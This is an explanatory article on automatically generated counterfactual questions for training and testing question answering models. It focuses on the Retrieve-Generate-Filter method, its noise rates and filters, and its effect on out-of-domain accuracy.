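# Automatically generated counterfactual questions for robust question answering

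## Why question answering models are tested with small changes to the question

In question answering, a program receives a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, usually a short one such as a name or a date. Researchers train a model on many thousands of questions with known answers, then test it on other questions from the same collection. A high score can mislead because the model may have learned a shortcut (also called a spurious correlation), an accidental pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. The test will not reveal the shortcut because the same pattern holds in the test questions.

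One way to expose a shortcut is to change a question slightly, so that the right answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes too. The new question and its answer form a counterfactual example. People wrote the early examples by hand, but programs soon began generating them in large numbers, both for testing and for counterfactual augmentation, which means adding them to the original training data in the hope that the model will unlearn the shortcut.

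### Tasks, scores and datasets

Question answering has two main forms. In reading comprehension, the model receives a passage along with the question and finds the answer there. In open-domain question answering, it receives only the question and usually has to search a large text collection, such as Wikipedia, before answering. A question is answerable if the passage, or the collection in the open-domain task, contains its answer. A single example is a triple of question, passage and answer.

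Two scores recur in the literature, and *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used both. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Both scores ignore punctuation and articles. Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the model returns "movement of the monsoon trough". The exact match score is 0. For F1, P is 2/4 and R is 2/2, which gives 0.67. Small differences like this account for most of the gap between human answers and a perfect score. On the SQuAD test set, human answers reached 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. The human score also depends on how it is measured. *SQuAD* reports 90.5 F1 on its development set, while *NewsQA*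 (2016) reports 80.7 for people on SQuAD using a different method.

A model trained on one dataset often does worse on out-of-domain data, which is test data from a different source or of a different kind. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) put 18 datasets into a single format, let ten teams train on six of them and scored the results on the other twelve. The best system averaged 72.5 F1. Seven of the ten datasets below belong to that collection, and many later experiments take their out-of-domain tests from it.

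| Dataset | Where the questions come from | Where the answers lie |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real queries to Google's search engine | Wikipedia pages from the top search results |
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers who had the paragraph in front of them | Wikipedia paragraphs |
| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz-league websites | Web pages from a Bing search |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers; each question takes several steps of reasoning | Pairs of linked Wikipedia paragraphs |
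| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | Abstracts of scientific articles |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers who saw only a headline and summary | CNN news articles |
| DROP | Crowdworkers; many questions involve counting, sorting or arithmetic | Wikipedia paragraphs, many on football games, censuses and wars |
| Quoref | Questions that turn on whom or what a pronoun or similar phrase refers to | A supplied passage |
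| AmbigQA | Questions from the open-domain version of Natural Questions, rewritten once for each plausible answer | No supplied passage |
| AdversarialQA | People who wrote questions against a particular model | A supplied passage |

The usual starting point is *Natural Questions* (Redfield, Epstein and colleagues, 2019), which has 307,373 training examples. Annotators marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer where the page contained them. The people who typed the queries had not seen the page, whereas SQuAD's writers had, so SQuAD's questions can easily echo the sentences that answer them, even though the interface blocked copying and urged writers to use their own words. AmbigQA and AdversarialQA serve mostly as difficult tests. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) covers 14,042 questions and reports that more than half of those in the open-domain version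 of Natural Questions were ambiguous. AdversarialQA comes from *Beat the AI* (2020). Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, used both sets to test models they had trained on generated questions.

### A sentence that distracts the model

An early experiment showed a model using a shortcut to answer questions. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of SQuAD passages without changing the question or its correct answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Given the original passage, the model correctly answered John Elway. It switched to Jeff Dean when the passage included an extra sentence about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

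A program produced the raw sentences in three steps. It first changed the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and swapping names and numbers for similar ones. For example, a question about ABC and domestic television became one about NBC and foreign television. Next it took a false answer of the same type as the true one from a fixed list. Finally it combined the altered question and the false answer into a statement, such as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. If several sentences remained, the test used the one that lowered the model's score the most.

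Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, a worst-case figure because of the final selection. With a single approved sentence picked at random, the models still averaged only about 47, while people dropped from 92.6 to 89.2. In 96.6% of the failures of the four models that Jia and Liang examined closely, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. Those models had learned, at least in part, to find a sentence that shares words with the question and return a phrase of the right type from it, which works well in ordinary SQuAD passages. Later work took up this mechanism. The scores themselves don't show how present models perform, since all sixteen systems date from 2016 and 2017.

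Jia and Liang also tried to fix this by retraining one model with a raw distracting sentence added to each training passage. Its F1 on the distracting test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the test by moving the distracting sentence to the beginning of the passage and drawing the false answers from a different list. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few familiar false answers. Training on any altered examples carries the same risk, since a model can learn patterns specific to the process that made the alterations.

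### What a minimal pair can separate

Jia and Liang called the underlying weakness overstability, meaning that the model treats two statements as equivalent when a small difference in wording has changed the meaning. Their test uses a decoy to detect this weakness indirectly, while a minimal pair tests for it directly. The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics, where it means two words that differ by a single sound and have different meanings. Here it means two examples with nearly the same wording but different right answers.

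Many questions about wars in DROP ask which of two events happened first, and the passages mostly narrate events in the order they occurred. A model that always names the event mentioned first will therefore score well on these questions without using the dates. Swapping the two dates in the passage changes the right answer but not the model's answer, so the model gets exactly one of the two versions right. No rule that relies only on what the two versions share can get both right, and guessing at random between the two events would do so only a quarter of the time. It therefore makes sense to give credit only when both answers are correct.

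Small changes to the question can also expose models that ignore the question entirely. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) reports that in earlier work, models could often match their published scores on question answering benchmarks with either the question or the passage hidden. If two questions about the same passage have different answers, a model that ignores the question must get at least one wrong.

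### Pairs that people wrote

Kaushik and colleagues studied two tasks other than question answering: sentiment analysis (deciding whether a film review is positive or negative) and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). They asked crowdworkers to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. A bidirectional LSTM, a type of model common at the time, was trained on 1,707 original reviews. It classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text, dropped only from 87.4% to 82.2%. On inference, BERT's accuracy fell much further, from 72.2% on the original pairs to 39.7% on pairs with a revised first sentence.

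Training on the originals and the revisions together lifted the LSTM to about 92% on revised reviews, with no loss on the originals. Training on the same number of reviews, all originals, brought it to only 59.6%. Simple models give "horror" a negative weight because it occurs more often in negative reviews, but an editor who turns a negative review into a positive one has no reason to delete the word. Once both versions are in the training data, "horror" appears under both labels and stops predicting either. Researchers soon disputed how far the benefit extends beyond the particular edits in the training set.

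In pilot studies, workers spent roughly five minutes on each review and four on each sentence. At 65 cents a revision and 15 cents a check, the study cost $10,778.14, or a little under a dollar for each of the roughly 11,500 revised examples that passed checking. The study left question answering for future work.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to question answering, for testing only, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a test example plus slightly changed versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. They wanted experts, ideally the people who had built the dataset, to write these versions without consulting a model, so that the changes would reflect the task and not one model's weaknesses. For DROP, they added reasoning steps to a question, reversed its meaning ("shortest" to "longest"), or changed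 the order of events. They made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets every example right, including the original.

| Dataset | F1, original test | F1, changed examples | Sets fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |

The changed questions might simply be harder. Gardner and colleagues checked this on Quoref and three other datasets by answering a sample themselves, and nobody answered examples they had written. Human scores on Quoref did fall, from 95.2 to 88.4, but by less than half as much as the model's. DROP was not among the four datasets, so part of the model's 25.7-point fall there could reflect harder questions, although the model did worst on reordered events (47.3 F1), where the shortcut of following the passage's order would fail.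 Failing a contrast set reveals a fault, but passing one cannot rule out faults elsewhere because it covers only a handful of neighbouring examples.

A contrast set used only for testing takes little time to write. For DROP, three annotators needed about 16 hours to write and check 947 examples; for Quoref, four annotators spent about 35 hours on 700. Most of the ten datasets took one to three minutes per example. At that rate, writing one changed question for every training example in Natural Questions would take roughly 5,000 to 15,000 hours of expert work. The main argument for automatic methods is that a training set would take experts so much longer to write than a test set. Gardner and colleagues doubted that such methods could work, because a program that reliably alters an example so that its answer changes would, in most cases, already have to be able to perform the task.

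### Why a question is harder to edit than a review

An editor who reverses the sentiment of a film review knows the new label in advance because there are only two labels. For example, if a review calls a film a stinker and the editor makes it a classic, with a top score to match, the label changes from negative to positive. A question has no opposite answer, so an editor who changes one can't work out the new answer just by switching labels.

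Sensible variations of a question can depend on facts that the question doesn't state. Paranjape and colleagues give the example "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?", a question about an Australian football club to which their data give the answer Trent Cotchin. One variation asks who captained Richmond's women's team, which the editor can think of only by knowing that the club has one. Another asks who was captain in 1998, which requires knowing that the captaincy passes from one player to another. A fixed editing rule, such as swapping "shortest" for "longest", would produce neither variation.

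The new question needs its own answer. Changing the year to 1998 may make "Trent Cotchin" wrong, but it does not supply the correct name, which is needed to train or score a model with the example. A person has to look up the name, or a program has to find a text that contains it. A different answer also does not prove that the question has a different meaning. Min and colleagues found that many real queries are ambiguous, so a second name may be another correct answer to the original question under a different reading.

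A small change can leave a question without an answer. "Who captained the club in 2050?" is as grammatical as the same question about 1998 and differs only in the year, but it has no answer. Unanswerable questions are more common in reading comprehension, because the answer has to be in one particular passage. The question about 1998 can be answered in the open-domain task if the collection records that year's captain, but not in reading comprehension if the passage covers only the current squad.

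The number of words changed in a question is a poor measure of how much its meaning has changed. Replacing "captain" with "coach" in "Who was the captain of Richmond in 1998?" changes only one word, but the new question is about a different job and probably a different person. "Who captained Richmond in 1998?" differs from the original by more words and means the same thing. A program can keep its edits short by counting changed words, but the count does not show whether the result is a close variation, a paraphrase or a question about something else.

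## How Retrieve-Generate-Filter makes new questions

Retrieve-Generate-Filter, the method of Paranjape and colleagues, finds new answers before writing the questions, whereas an editor who starts with a question has to think of a sensible change and then look up the new answer. A search system finds passages containing wrong answers to the original question. A second model writes questions that those answers would fit, and a filter removes questions that look faulty and picks the one closest in wording to the original. Nobody writes or labels the new examples by hand, though every model involved was trained on the human-labelled examples in Natural Questions. Paranjape and colleagues published the final version of the paper in May 2022 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, and the method's components are small by present standards.

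The method turns a triple (q, c, a) of question, passage and answer into a new triple (q′, c′, a′) in which all three parts differ. The two triples are therefore not a strict minimal pair, and because each question has its own passage, a model that ignores the questions could still answer both correctly. Paranjape and colleagues accepted this looser definition because keeping the passage fixed gave a narrower range of questions. The open-domain task omits the passage, so only the question and answer change.

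### Finding near-misses

The search system is REALM. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, combined a retriever, which searches Wikipedia, with a reader, which picks an answer out of each passage found. They divided a copy of English Wikipedia from December 2018 into just over 13 million passages. The retriever converts the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and scores each passage by the inner product of its vector with the question's. It then turns the scores into probabilities, and the system combines them with the reader's:

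p(a | q) = Σ p(c | q) · p(a | q, c)

The sum runs over passages c. An answer scores well if the reader rates it as plausible in passages that the retriever rates as relevant. Since 13 million passages are too many to process for each question, the reader gets only the top five.

Guu and colleagues trained the retriever without labels showing which passages were relevant. They hid names and dates in ordinary sentences and trained the system to restore them using retrieved passages. Training raised a passage's score if it made the hidden words more likely than the retrieved passages did on average. In one sentence, about constructing an equilateral triangle, the hidden word was "Fermat". A passage about a polygon with 257 sides helped restore it because both 3 and 257 are Fermat primes. This training favors passages with useful content, even if they share few words with the query.

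An ordinary question answering system returns its top answer and discards the others, which Retrieve-Generate-Filter uses to make new questions. The correct answer to the question about Richmond's captain is Trent Cotchin, but REALM also returns passages about Jeff Hogg, who was captain in the mid-1990s, Jess Kennedy, who captained the women's team, and Steve Morris, who captained the reserve team. The method drops every passage whose extracted answer is among the reference answers. The remaining answers are wrong for the original question but often right for a similar one.

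REALM produces many near-misses. Its best configuration scored 40.4 EM on the open-domain version of Natural Questions, so its first choice failed to match a reference answer about six times in ten. Some of those failures will be correct answers missing from the reference list, or answers to another reading of an ambiguous question. For "who wrote the treasure of the sierra madre", REALM finds passages about the book, its film adaptation and a battle fought in the Sierra de las Cruces mountains. The film's writer is a reasonable answer and the battle has little to do with the question beyond part of a name, but comparing answers with the reference list cannot distinguish these cases.

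### Writing a question for a known answer

A version of T5 with about three billion parameters, which takes text as input and outputs text, generates the questions. Paranjape and colleagues trained it on Natural Questions in reverse. The input was a Wikipedia article's title and a passage with the short answer marked, and the target output was the question a person originally typed. Given the passage about the women's team with "Jess Kennedy" marked, the trained model can write "Who captained the women's team?" If a different name were marked in the same passage, the model would need to write a different question.

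The model that writes the new questions never receives the original question. Any resemblance between a new question and the original comes from the retrieval step, which found a passage relevant to the original, and from the later selection among candidates, so the number of candidates matters. According to the main text, the model writes 15 questions for each near-miss using beam search, which extends the most probable partial questions word by word. According to the appendix, the search has a width of 15 but keeps only the top question. Under the first description, the later selection has up to 15 times as many questions to choose from, and Paranjape and colleagues do not reconcile the two descriptions.

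A real passage supplies the background knowledge that an editing rule lacks. The question generator doesn't need to have learned that Richmond has a women's team, because the passage it is given describes one. Starting from a passage also makes unanswerable questions less likely, since the answer is found before the question is written. No Wikipedia passage names the captain in 2050, so no near-miss should lead to a question about that year.

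Even so, the generated question can be wrong, because nothing forces it to connect the real passage and the real name correctly. The model may attribute one person's role to another, or leave out the detail that makes the answer unique. If the passage mentions the marked name only in passing, there may be no natural question for it to answer. In the open-domain task, the question must also make sense without the passage. "Who captained the team in 1994?" is clear beside a passage about Richmond, but doesn't identify the team on its own. Grammar is rarely the problem, as Paranjape and colleagues judged almost 96% of a sample of 100 questions to be fluent.

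### Asking the question back

To catch questions that do not fit their answers, the method uses a round-trip check. The check comes from Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, who wanted millions of extra training questions and were not trying to make counterfactual examples. They trained three separate models and applied them in sequence to unlabelled text:

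1. The first model picks a possible answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a passage about Boston playing in the first modern World Series.
2. The second writes a question for that answer: "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. The third receives the passage and the question, without the intended answer, and produces an answer of its own.
4. If the two answers match, the triple joins the training data. Otherwise the program discards it.

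The check measures agreement between models, which is only indirect evidence that a triple is correct. Alberti and colleagues inspected 90 triples by hand. Of the 46 that had passed, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed. So the check discarded some correct triples, and most of those it kept were wrong. Models trained on the filtered questions nonetheless did better than models trained on the same number of unfiltered ones. Alberti and colleagues did not formally explain why the check helps, and left that to future work.

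Paranjape and colleagues replaced the single checking model with six. All were T5-large models trained on Natural Questions for reading comprehension, and they differed only in the random seeds that set the order of the training examples and the initial state of the optimiser. According to the main text, a triple passes if at least five of the six agree on the answer, but the appendix requires "more than 5 out of 6", which means all six.

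Whichever threshold applied, the check removed only about 5% of the triples. In the 2019 work, it discarded 60 to 70% of the models' output: 8 million passages yielded 2.4 million surviving triples from models trained on a version of SQuAD and 3.2 million from models trained on Natural Questions. The later pipeline used a much larger model to write questions, which probably made fewer mistakes. Its answers also came from REALM's reader, which had already scored them as plausible, whereas Alberti and colleagues drew each answer at random from their first model's top ten. Both differences would raise the pass rate, so the check could have discarded few triples without being lax. Whether it was lax depends on how many faulty triples remained.

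### Choosing the closest question

When several questions survive for one original, the method keeps the one with the smallest edit distance from the original, counted in words. Changing "when is marvel's cloak and dagger coming out?" to "when was marvel's cloak and dagger announced?" takes three edits: "is" becomes "was", "coming" becomes "announced", and "out" is removed. The distance should be above zero, because a distance of zero would mean the same question with a different answer attached.

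Questions made from REALM's higher-ranked passages were on average closer to the original question, measured by edit distance. To their surprise, Paranjape and colleagues also found that questions from retrieved passages were closer than ones generated from the original example's own passage. They suggest this is because REALM's near-misses tend to be the same kind of thing as the true answer. If the original answer is a person, the near-miss is usually a person too, and the new question can keep much of the original wording. An arbitrary phrase from the original passage might be a date or a stadium, which needs a different sort of question.

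Edit distance doesn't show what kind of change has occurred, so Paranjape and colleagues sorted the changes using a scheme for explaining answers from *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020). The scheme divides a question into references, which are phrases that pick out particular things, and a predicate, which is what the question asks about them. In "who wrote the film howl's moving castle", the reference is "the film howl's moving castle" and the predicate is "who wrote X". A passage sentence supports an answer if it refers to the same film and its predicate ("written and directed by") implies the question's predicate.

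Changes between two questions fall into three kinds, based on the questions' references and predicates. The table shows how Paranjape and colleagues classified three questions generated from "who is the captain of richmond football club?" The last column counts word-level edits, with words split at spaces.

| Generated question | What changed | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| who is the captain of richmond's vfl reserve team? | Reference | 4 |
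| who wears number 9 for richmond football club? | Predicate | 4 |
| who did graham negate in the grand final last year? | Both | 9 |

The distance correctly ranks the third question last, but it ties the first two, although one is still about a captain and the other is about a shirt number. "Who captained the women's team?" needs six edits and would rank below both, even though it is closer in meaning to the original than the question about number 9. Paranjape and colleagues chose this crude measure on purpose, because a short list of permitted changes could teach the model only those changes, and they preferred to get variety from retrieval.

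They used the sorting for analysis, to build test sets and in one later training experiment, but not to select the main training set. The sorting relies on another T5 model, trained on the human annotations that Lamm and colleagues collected, to divide each question into its parts. Dividing questions this way is difficult. Lamm and colleagues' scheme covered only 77% of the valid Natural Questions examples they examined, and most of the rest had answers that depended on more than one sentence. Their best model reached 72.6 F1 at finding the matching references when given the correct answer.

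The rule for comparing the parts adds further errors. It treats two references as the same only if their text is identical, and two predicates as the same if they begin with the same string of more than ten characters. If the rule is applied literally and spaces count, "who is the captain of X" and "who is the coach of X" have the same predicate because both begin with "who is the c". The rule also treats "who captained X" and "who is captain of X" as different predicates, although it was meant to ignore such small differences in phrasing.

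Paranjape and colleagues sorted 100 randomly chosen pairs by hand, which gives a more reliable picture of the mix. Half changed the reference and 30 changed the predicate, such as "who won the war between india and pakistan in 1948" becoming "who started the war". Another 13 made the question more specific, such as by changing when season 8 of a television series starts to when the second half of that season starts. Only one pair was a negation. Among questions generated from the original passage, 35% changed the reference, 30% changed the predicate and only 2% made the question more specific. Retrieval therefore seems to help most where several things share a name or description, because a search for one tends to find the others.

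The variety of the generated questions has limits. The single negation suggests that the method would be a poor way to test whether a model takes account of the word "not". The question-generation model also tends to produce forms of question that were already common in Natural Questions, so they make up an even larger share of the generated set than of the original data.

### The errors that remain

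Paranjape and colleagues checked samples of triples by hand before and after the round-trip check. They did the same for two comparison sets made with the same question writer, one from the original passages and one from random Wikipedia passages. The noise rate is the share of triples with an unanswerable question or a wrong answer.

| Source of the passage | Noise rate before the check | Noise rate after the check |
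|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by REALM | 29.8% | 25.3% |
| The original example | 27.9% | 20.7% |
| Random Wikipedia passage | 30.7% | 28.3% |

The noise rates before the check are similar for all three sources, so retrieval is probably not the main cause of the errors. The question writer is a more likely cause because it was the same in each case.

The check removes few of the faulty triples. Of 1,000 triples made from retrieved passages, 298 would be faulty at the first rate. Discarding 5% leaves 950, of which about 240 would be faulty at the second rate, a drop of 58, or about a fifth. But the check discarded only 50 triples, so it removed at most 50 of the 298 faulty ones, or about a sixth. The two results differ slightly because the noise rates are estimates from samples and the 5% is approximate. Either way, at least four in five faulty triples remain, and about a quarter of the triples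 used for training are faulty.

Those estimates are uncertain. The appendix reports 300 hand-checked examples, which gives each rate a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the ranges are roughly 25 to 35% before the check and 20 to 30% after it. If the two samples were separate, the fall of 4.5 points has a margin of about 7, so it could be due to chance. But the rate also fell in both comparison sets, which makes a small real effect more likely than none. The main text gives the sample size as 100, which would widen the margin on each rate to about 9 points. The appendix's figures don't entirely fit a sample of 300 either, since 76 out of 300 is 25.3% but no whole number out of 300 gives 29.8%.

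Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) independently checked 50 examples made with Retrieve-Generate-Filter for *CATFOOD*, a study of using large language models to write questions, and found about 20% faulty. With so few examples, the margin of error is about 11 points, so their figure is compatible with 25%.

Paranjape and colleagues describe three common classes of error, each with an example:

- **Nonsensical question.** A passage about managing computer security compares the process to a cycle devised by W. Edwards Deming. With Deming's name marked as the answer, the model wrote "the security management process is similar to the itil?", where ITIL is a set of practices for running computer services. The answer doesn't fit the question in any way.
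- **Incomplete question.** For the answer "general relativity", the model wrote "which theory states that all motion is a function of?" and stopped before naming what motion is a function of.
- **Right type, wrong entity.** A passage about the actress Ruth McDevitt records that she played Mom Peepers in the comedy *Mister Peepers* and later appeared in another series with Ann Sheridan. The marked answer was Ann Sheridan, and the question was "who played the mother on mr peepers?" The correct answer is McDevitt.

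The third class is probably the most harmful in training. The question is clear and the passage answers it, but the triple gives the wrong name as the answer, so training penalizes a model for reading the passage correctly. A careful reading model should return McDevitt, and the check should then reject the triple. Paranjape and colleagues do not say whether their three examples had passed the check.

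The six models failed to catch more than 80% of the faulty triples. If each model had accepted a faulty triple half the time, independently of the others, at least five of the six would have accepted it in only 7 cases out of 64, or 11%. So either each model accepts nearly every faulty triple or the models tend to make the same mistakes, and both are plausible.

The six models share an architecture and a training set. Using different random seeds can expose errors that depend on the order of training, but not errors that all six models learn from the data. When Lamm and colleagues re-examined Natural Questions examples labeled with a short answer, they judged that 10% had no valid short answer in the passage. The question generator was trained on the same dataset and may have learned the same errors, in which case it and the six models would accept the same bad match between question and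 answer. Shortcuts cause a similar problem. A reading model that tends to return a name of the right type near words from the question can accept a faulty triple because of the same shortcut that counterfactual training is meant to correct.

The test scores also suggest that the reading models make many of the same mistakes. On Natural Questions, a single model scored 70.91 EM and a vote of six scored 71.29. If their errors had been largely independent, the vote would have corrected many of them and gained much more than 0.38 points.

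One possible remedy is to use a different kind of checker. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) had already proposed checking with a different, preferably stronger, model than the one being trained. That would help with mistakes that come from a weak reader or a particular architecture, but less with those that come from the data, because the checkers in that work still learned from the same labelled datasets. Later work did not always use a separate checker. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers, then answered its own questions again as the check. If a model that both writes and checks consistently misreads a passage, it gives the same wrong answer twice, and the triple passes. The round-trip check was still a standard filter in 2025, when *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant*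 (2025) described it as a way to help ensure that generated questions are answerable.

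## What training on Retrieve-Generate-Filter questions changes

About a quarter of the triples that Retrieve-Generate-Filter produces are faulty, so their usefulness as training data has to be tested by experiment. Paranjape and colleagues trained models on Natural Questions with and without the generated triples, then compared the models' accuracy on Natural Questions, on out-of-domain datasets and on pairs of closely related questions.

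The Retrieve-Generate-Filter experiments appear in both the first version of the paper, from 2021, and the final version, from 2022. Many of the reading comprehension scores differ between the two, including those of the model trained on the original data alone. Comparing the versions gives a rough idea of which gains are stable.

### The training sets and their controls

The main training set combined 90,000 original examples with 90,000 generated ones, so any improvement over training on the originals alone might come from the extra quantity. To test this, Paranjape and colleagues used equally large sets of questions from random passages and from the original passages as controls.

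If the random-passage control works as well as Retrieve-Generate-Filter, then any additional machine-written questions would work as well. Natural Questions leans heavily towards subjects such as sports teams, books and songs, so a passage selector built for PAQ, a collection of 65 million machine-written questions, was used to keep the control's mix of topics similar. The control's passages were therefore not completely random.

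The original-passage control tests whether searching for new passages is necessary. The original passage for the question about Richmond's captain is a table of the men's captains, so it can lead to a question about the captain in 1994 but not to one about the women's team.

For the final version, Paranjape and colleagues added a comparison with a vote of six models trained on the original data. Six such models had filtered the generated triples, so some of their combined judgement might have passed into the training set. An augmented model could then improve for the same reason that a vote improves on a single model. On Natural Questions, the vote gained only 0.38 points, so this effect is probably small there.

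Neither passage control fully isolates the effect of the search. In Retrieve-Generate-Filter, REALM's reader picks an answer based on the original question. In the controls, a separate T5 model picks likely answers from the passage without being given any question. A difference in the final scores could therefore come from the passages, the way the answers were chosen, or both.

### Accuracy when the passage is supplied

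The reading comprehension model was T5-large, which is small by present standards. The table shows exact match (EM) scores from the final version on three out-of-domain datasets, alongside the gain from the first version.

| Test set | Original data only | With generated triples | Gain, final version | Gain, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 35.90 | 42.89 | 6.99 | 7.58 |
| HotpotQA | 50.57 | 53.36 | 2.79 | 2.38 |
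| TriviaQA | 13.67 | 15.39 | 1.72 | 2.30 |

In the final version, the augmented model did slightly worse on SQuAD and on Natural Questions itself. The Natural Questions result is unsurprising, since giving up a shortcut doesn't help on questions where the shortcut works. The SQuAD result is more of a problem because SQuAD is out-of-domain for a model trained on Natural Questions, so the generated triples did not help on every unfamiliar dataset.

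The TriviaQA scores are hard to interpret because they start so low. The larger model, trained on Natural Questions, scored 13.67 EM, whereas Sachdeva and colleagues got 39.09 from a smaller model, RoBERTa-base, trained only on SQuAD. Reliance on shortcuts alone should not cause so large a gap. Something else in the setup, such as the way long passages were cut to fit the model, may have lowered the larger model's score. If so, the gain of 1.72 points is weak evidence about shortcuts.

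Most of the scores also come from a single training run. Paranjape and colleagues put the variation between runs at about 0.5 F1, far less than the gain on BioASQ but enough to matter for the small drops. Out-of-domain scores can vary more than that. Over three runs, the unaugmented model of Sachdeva and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.07 EM on SQuAD, its training domain, compared with 1.22 on BioASQ and 1.87 on TriviaQA. Their replication also found that adding Retrieve-Generate-Filter questions to SQuAD raised out-of-domain scores by an average of 2.94 EM, so the benefit is not limited to one run or one training set.

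The first version of the paper shows how the controls compare:

| Generated questions added | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | BioASQ | AdversarialQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.40 | 14.69 | 51.03 | 37.30 | 26.30 | 46.55 |
| From original passages | 70.60 | 13.24 | 45.59 | 31.98 | 20.50 | 43.45 |
| From random passages | 71.08 | 13.87 | 45.26 | 33.64 | 22.50 | 42.04 |
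| From retrieved passages | 70.68 | 16.99 | 53.41 | 44.88 | 28.20 | 47.61 |

Both controls raised the score on Natural Questions and lowered it everywhere else, so quantity can't explain the gains. Errors in the generated triples don't explain the difference either, because the questions from original passages had the lowest noise rate of the three sets but lowered the other scores as much as the questions from random passages did.

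It is still odd that adding 90,000 questions lowered a model's HotpotQA score by more than five points. The controls may have strengthened patterns specific to Natural Questions. The T5 model that picked their answers had learned which phrases Natural Questions annotators tend to mark, and the question generator then produced the usual kind of question for those phrases. REALM's reader had also trained on Natural Questions, but it was searching unfamiliar passages for an answer to a particular question, which may have led it to less typical phrases. If the choice of answers caused the drop, Retrieve-Generate-Filter's lead over the controls exaggerates the value of retrieval. Its gain over the original data alone would stand, since that comparison does not involve the controls.

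In the text of their paper's first version, Paranjape and colleagues report a lead over the random-passage control of 3 points on TriviaQA and 11 on HotpotQA. Their table matches the TriviaQA figure, but it shows the 11-point lead on BioASQ and a lead of about 8 points on HotpotQA.

### Accuracy when the model must search

For the open-domain task, Paranjape and colleagues continued training REALM on question-answer pairs without the passages. Curated TREC, in the last row, is a set of factual questions from a series of retrieval competitions.

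| Test set | Original data only | Plus original-passage questions | Plus random-passage questions | Plus retrieved-passage questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.09 | 37.86 | 38.40 | 39.01 |
| TriviaQA | 26.75 | 27.02 | 29.87 | 32.32 |
| AmbigQA | 22.43 | 23.65 | 24.13 | 26.98 |
| SQuAD | 14.25 | 15.01 | 14.55 | 16.94 |
| Curated TREC | 35.66 | 36.04 | 37.11 | 38.76 |

Here every kind of generated question helped on every test set, and the questions from retrieved passages helped most. On TriviaQA and AmbigQA, a large part of the improvement comes from having more data of any kind. Questions from random passages account for 3.12 of the 5.57 points gained on TriviaQA and 1.70 of the 4.55 gained on AmbigQA, but only 0.30 of the 2.69 gained on SQuAD.

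Paranjape and colleagues write that their method beats the next best approach, the random-passage control, by up to 6 EM points on TriviaQA, but the lead in their table is 2.45 points. Six points is close to the gain over training on the original data alone.

The baseline may also have been weak. REALM was trained on a single graphics processor, one example at a time, for two passes through Natural Questions, and its best published score on that dataset, 40.4 EM, is higher than any of the scores here. If the augmented models also made two passes, doubling the data doubled the number of training steps, and an undertrained model would benefit from the extra steps whatever the questions were. The random-passage control received the same number of examples as the augmented models, so their smaller lead over it is the better estimate of what the near-miss questions add.

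Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the method helps because similar questions with different answers teach the retriever which details matter. If two questions have almost the same vector, the retriever finds the same passages for both. Training on both questions, each with its own answer, might push the vectors apart.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on DPR, another widely used retriever, in *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*. They collected 3,343 small edits of questions in the Natural Questions training set, such as changing a question about when Australia stopped using one-cent coins to one about when it started. A question answering system using DPR's passages correctly answered 63% of the original training questions but only 20 to 25% of the edited ones. About 70% of the passages DPR found for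 an edited question were also among those it found for the original.

They then added 33,000 machine-written minimal edits, taken from PAQ, to DPR's training data. On the test edits derived from AmbigQA, the share of questions for which the first passage contained the answer fell from 28.5% to 25.2%. With a larger version of DPR it rose, but only from 26.8% to 27.7%. What helped both versions was an extra term in the training objective:

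L = L_QP + λ · s(q, q⁻)

L_QP is the usual objective, which brings a question's vector close to its own passage's vector. The new term, s(q, q⁻), is the inner product of the vectors for the original question and its edited version, and λ sets its weight. Lowering L therefore moves the two questions' vectors apart. With this term, the figures became 29.5% and 30.1%.

The setup differs from that of Paranjape and colleagues in the retriever, the source of the questions and the number added, so the weak result from extra data doesn't contradict their gains. But it makes their explanation less certain, because training a retriever on similar questions did not reliably improve its ability to tell them apart. REALM may have improved for another reason, such as training on a wider range of subjects. Zhang and colleagues also considered the Retrieve-Generate-Filter questions too noisy, and too loosely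 related to the originals, to use as a test of small edits.

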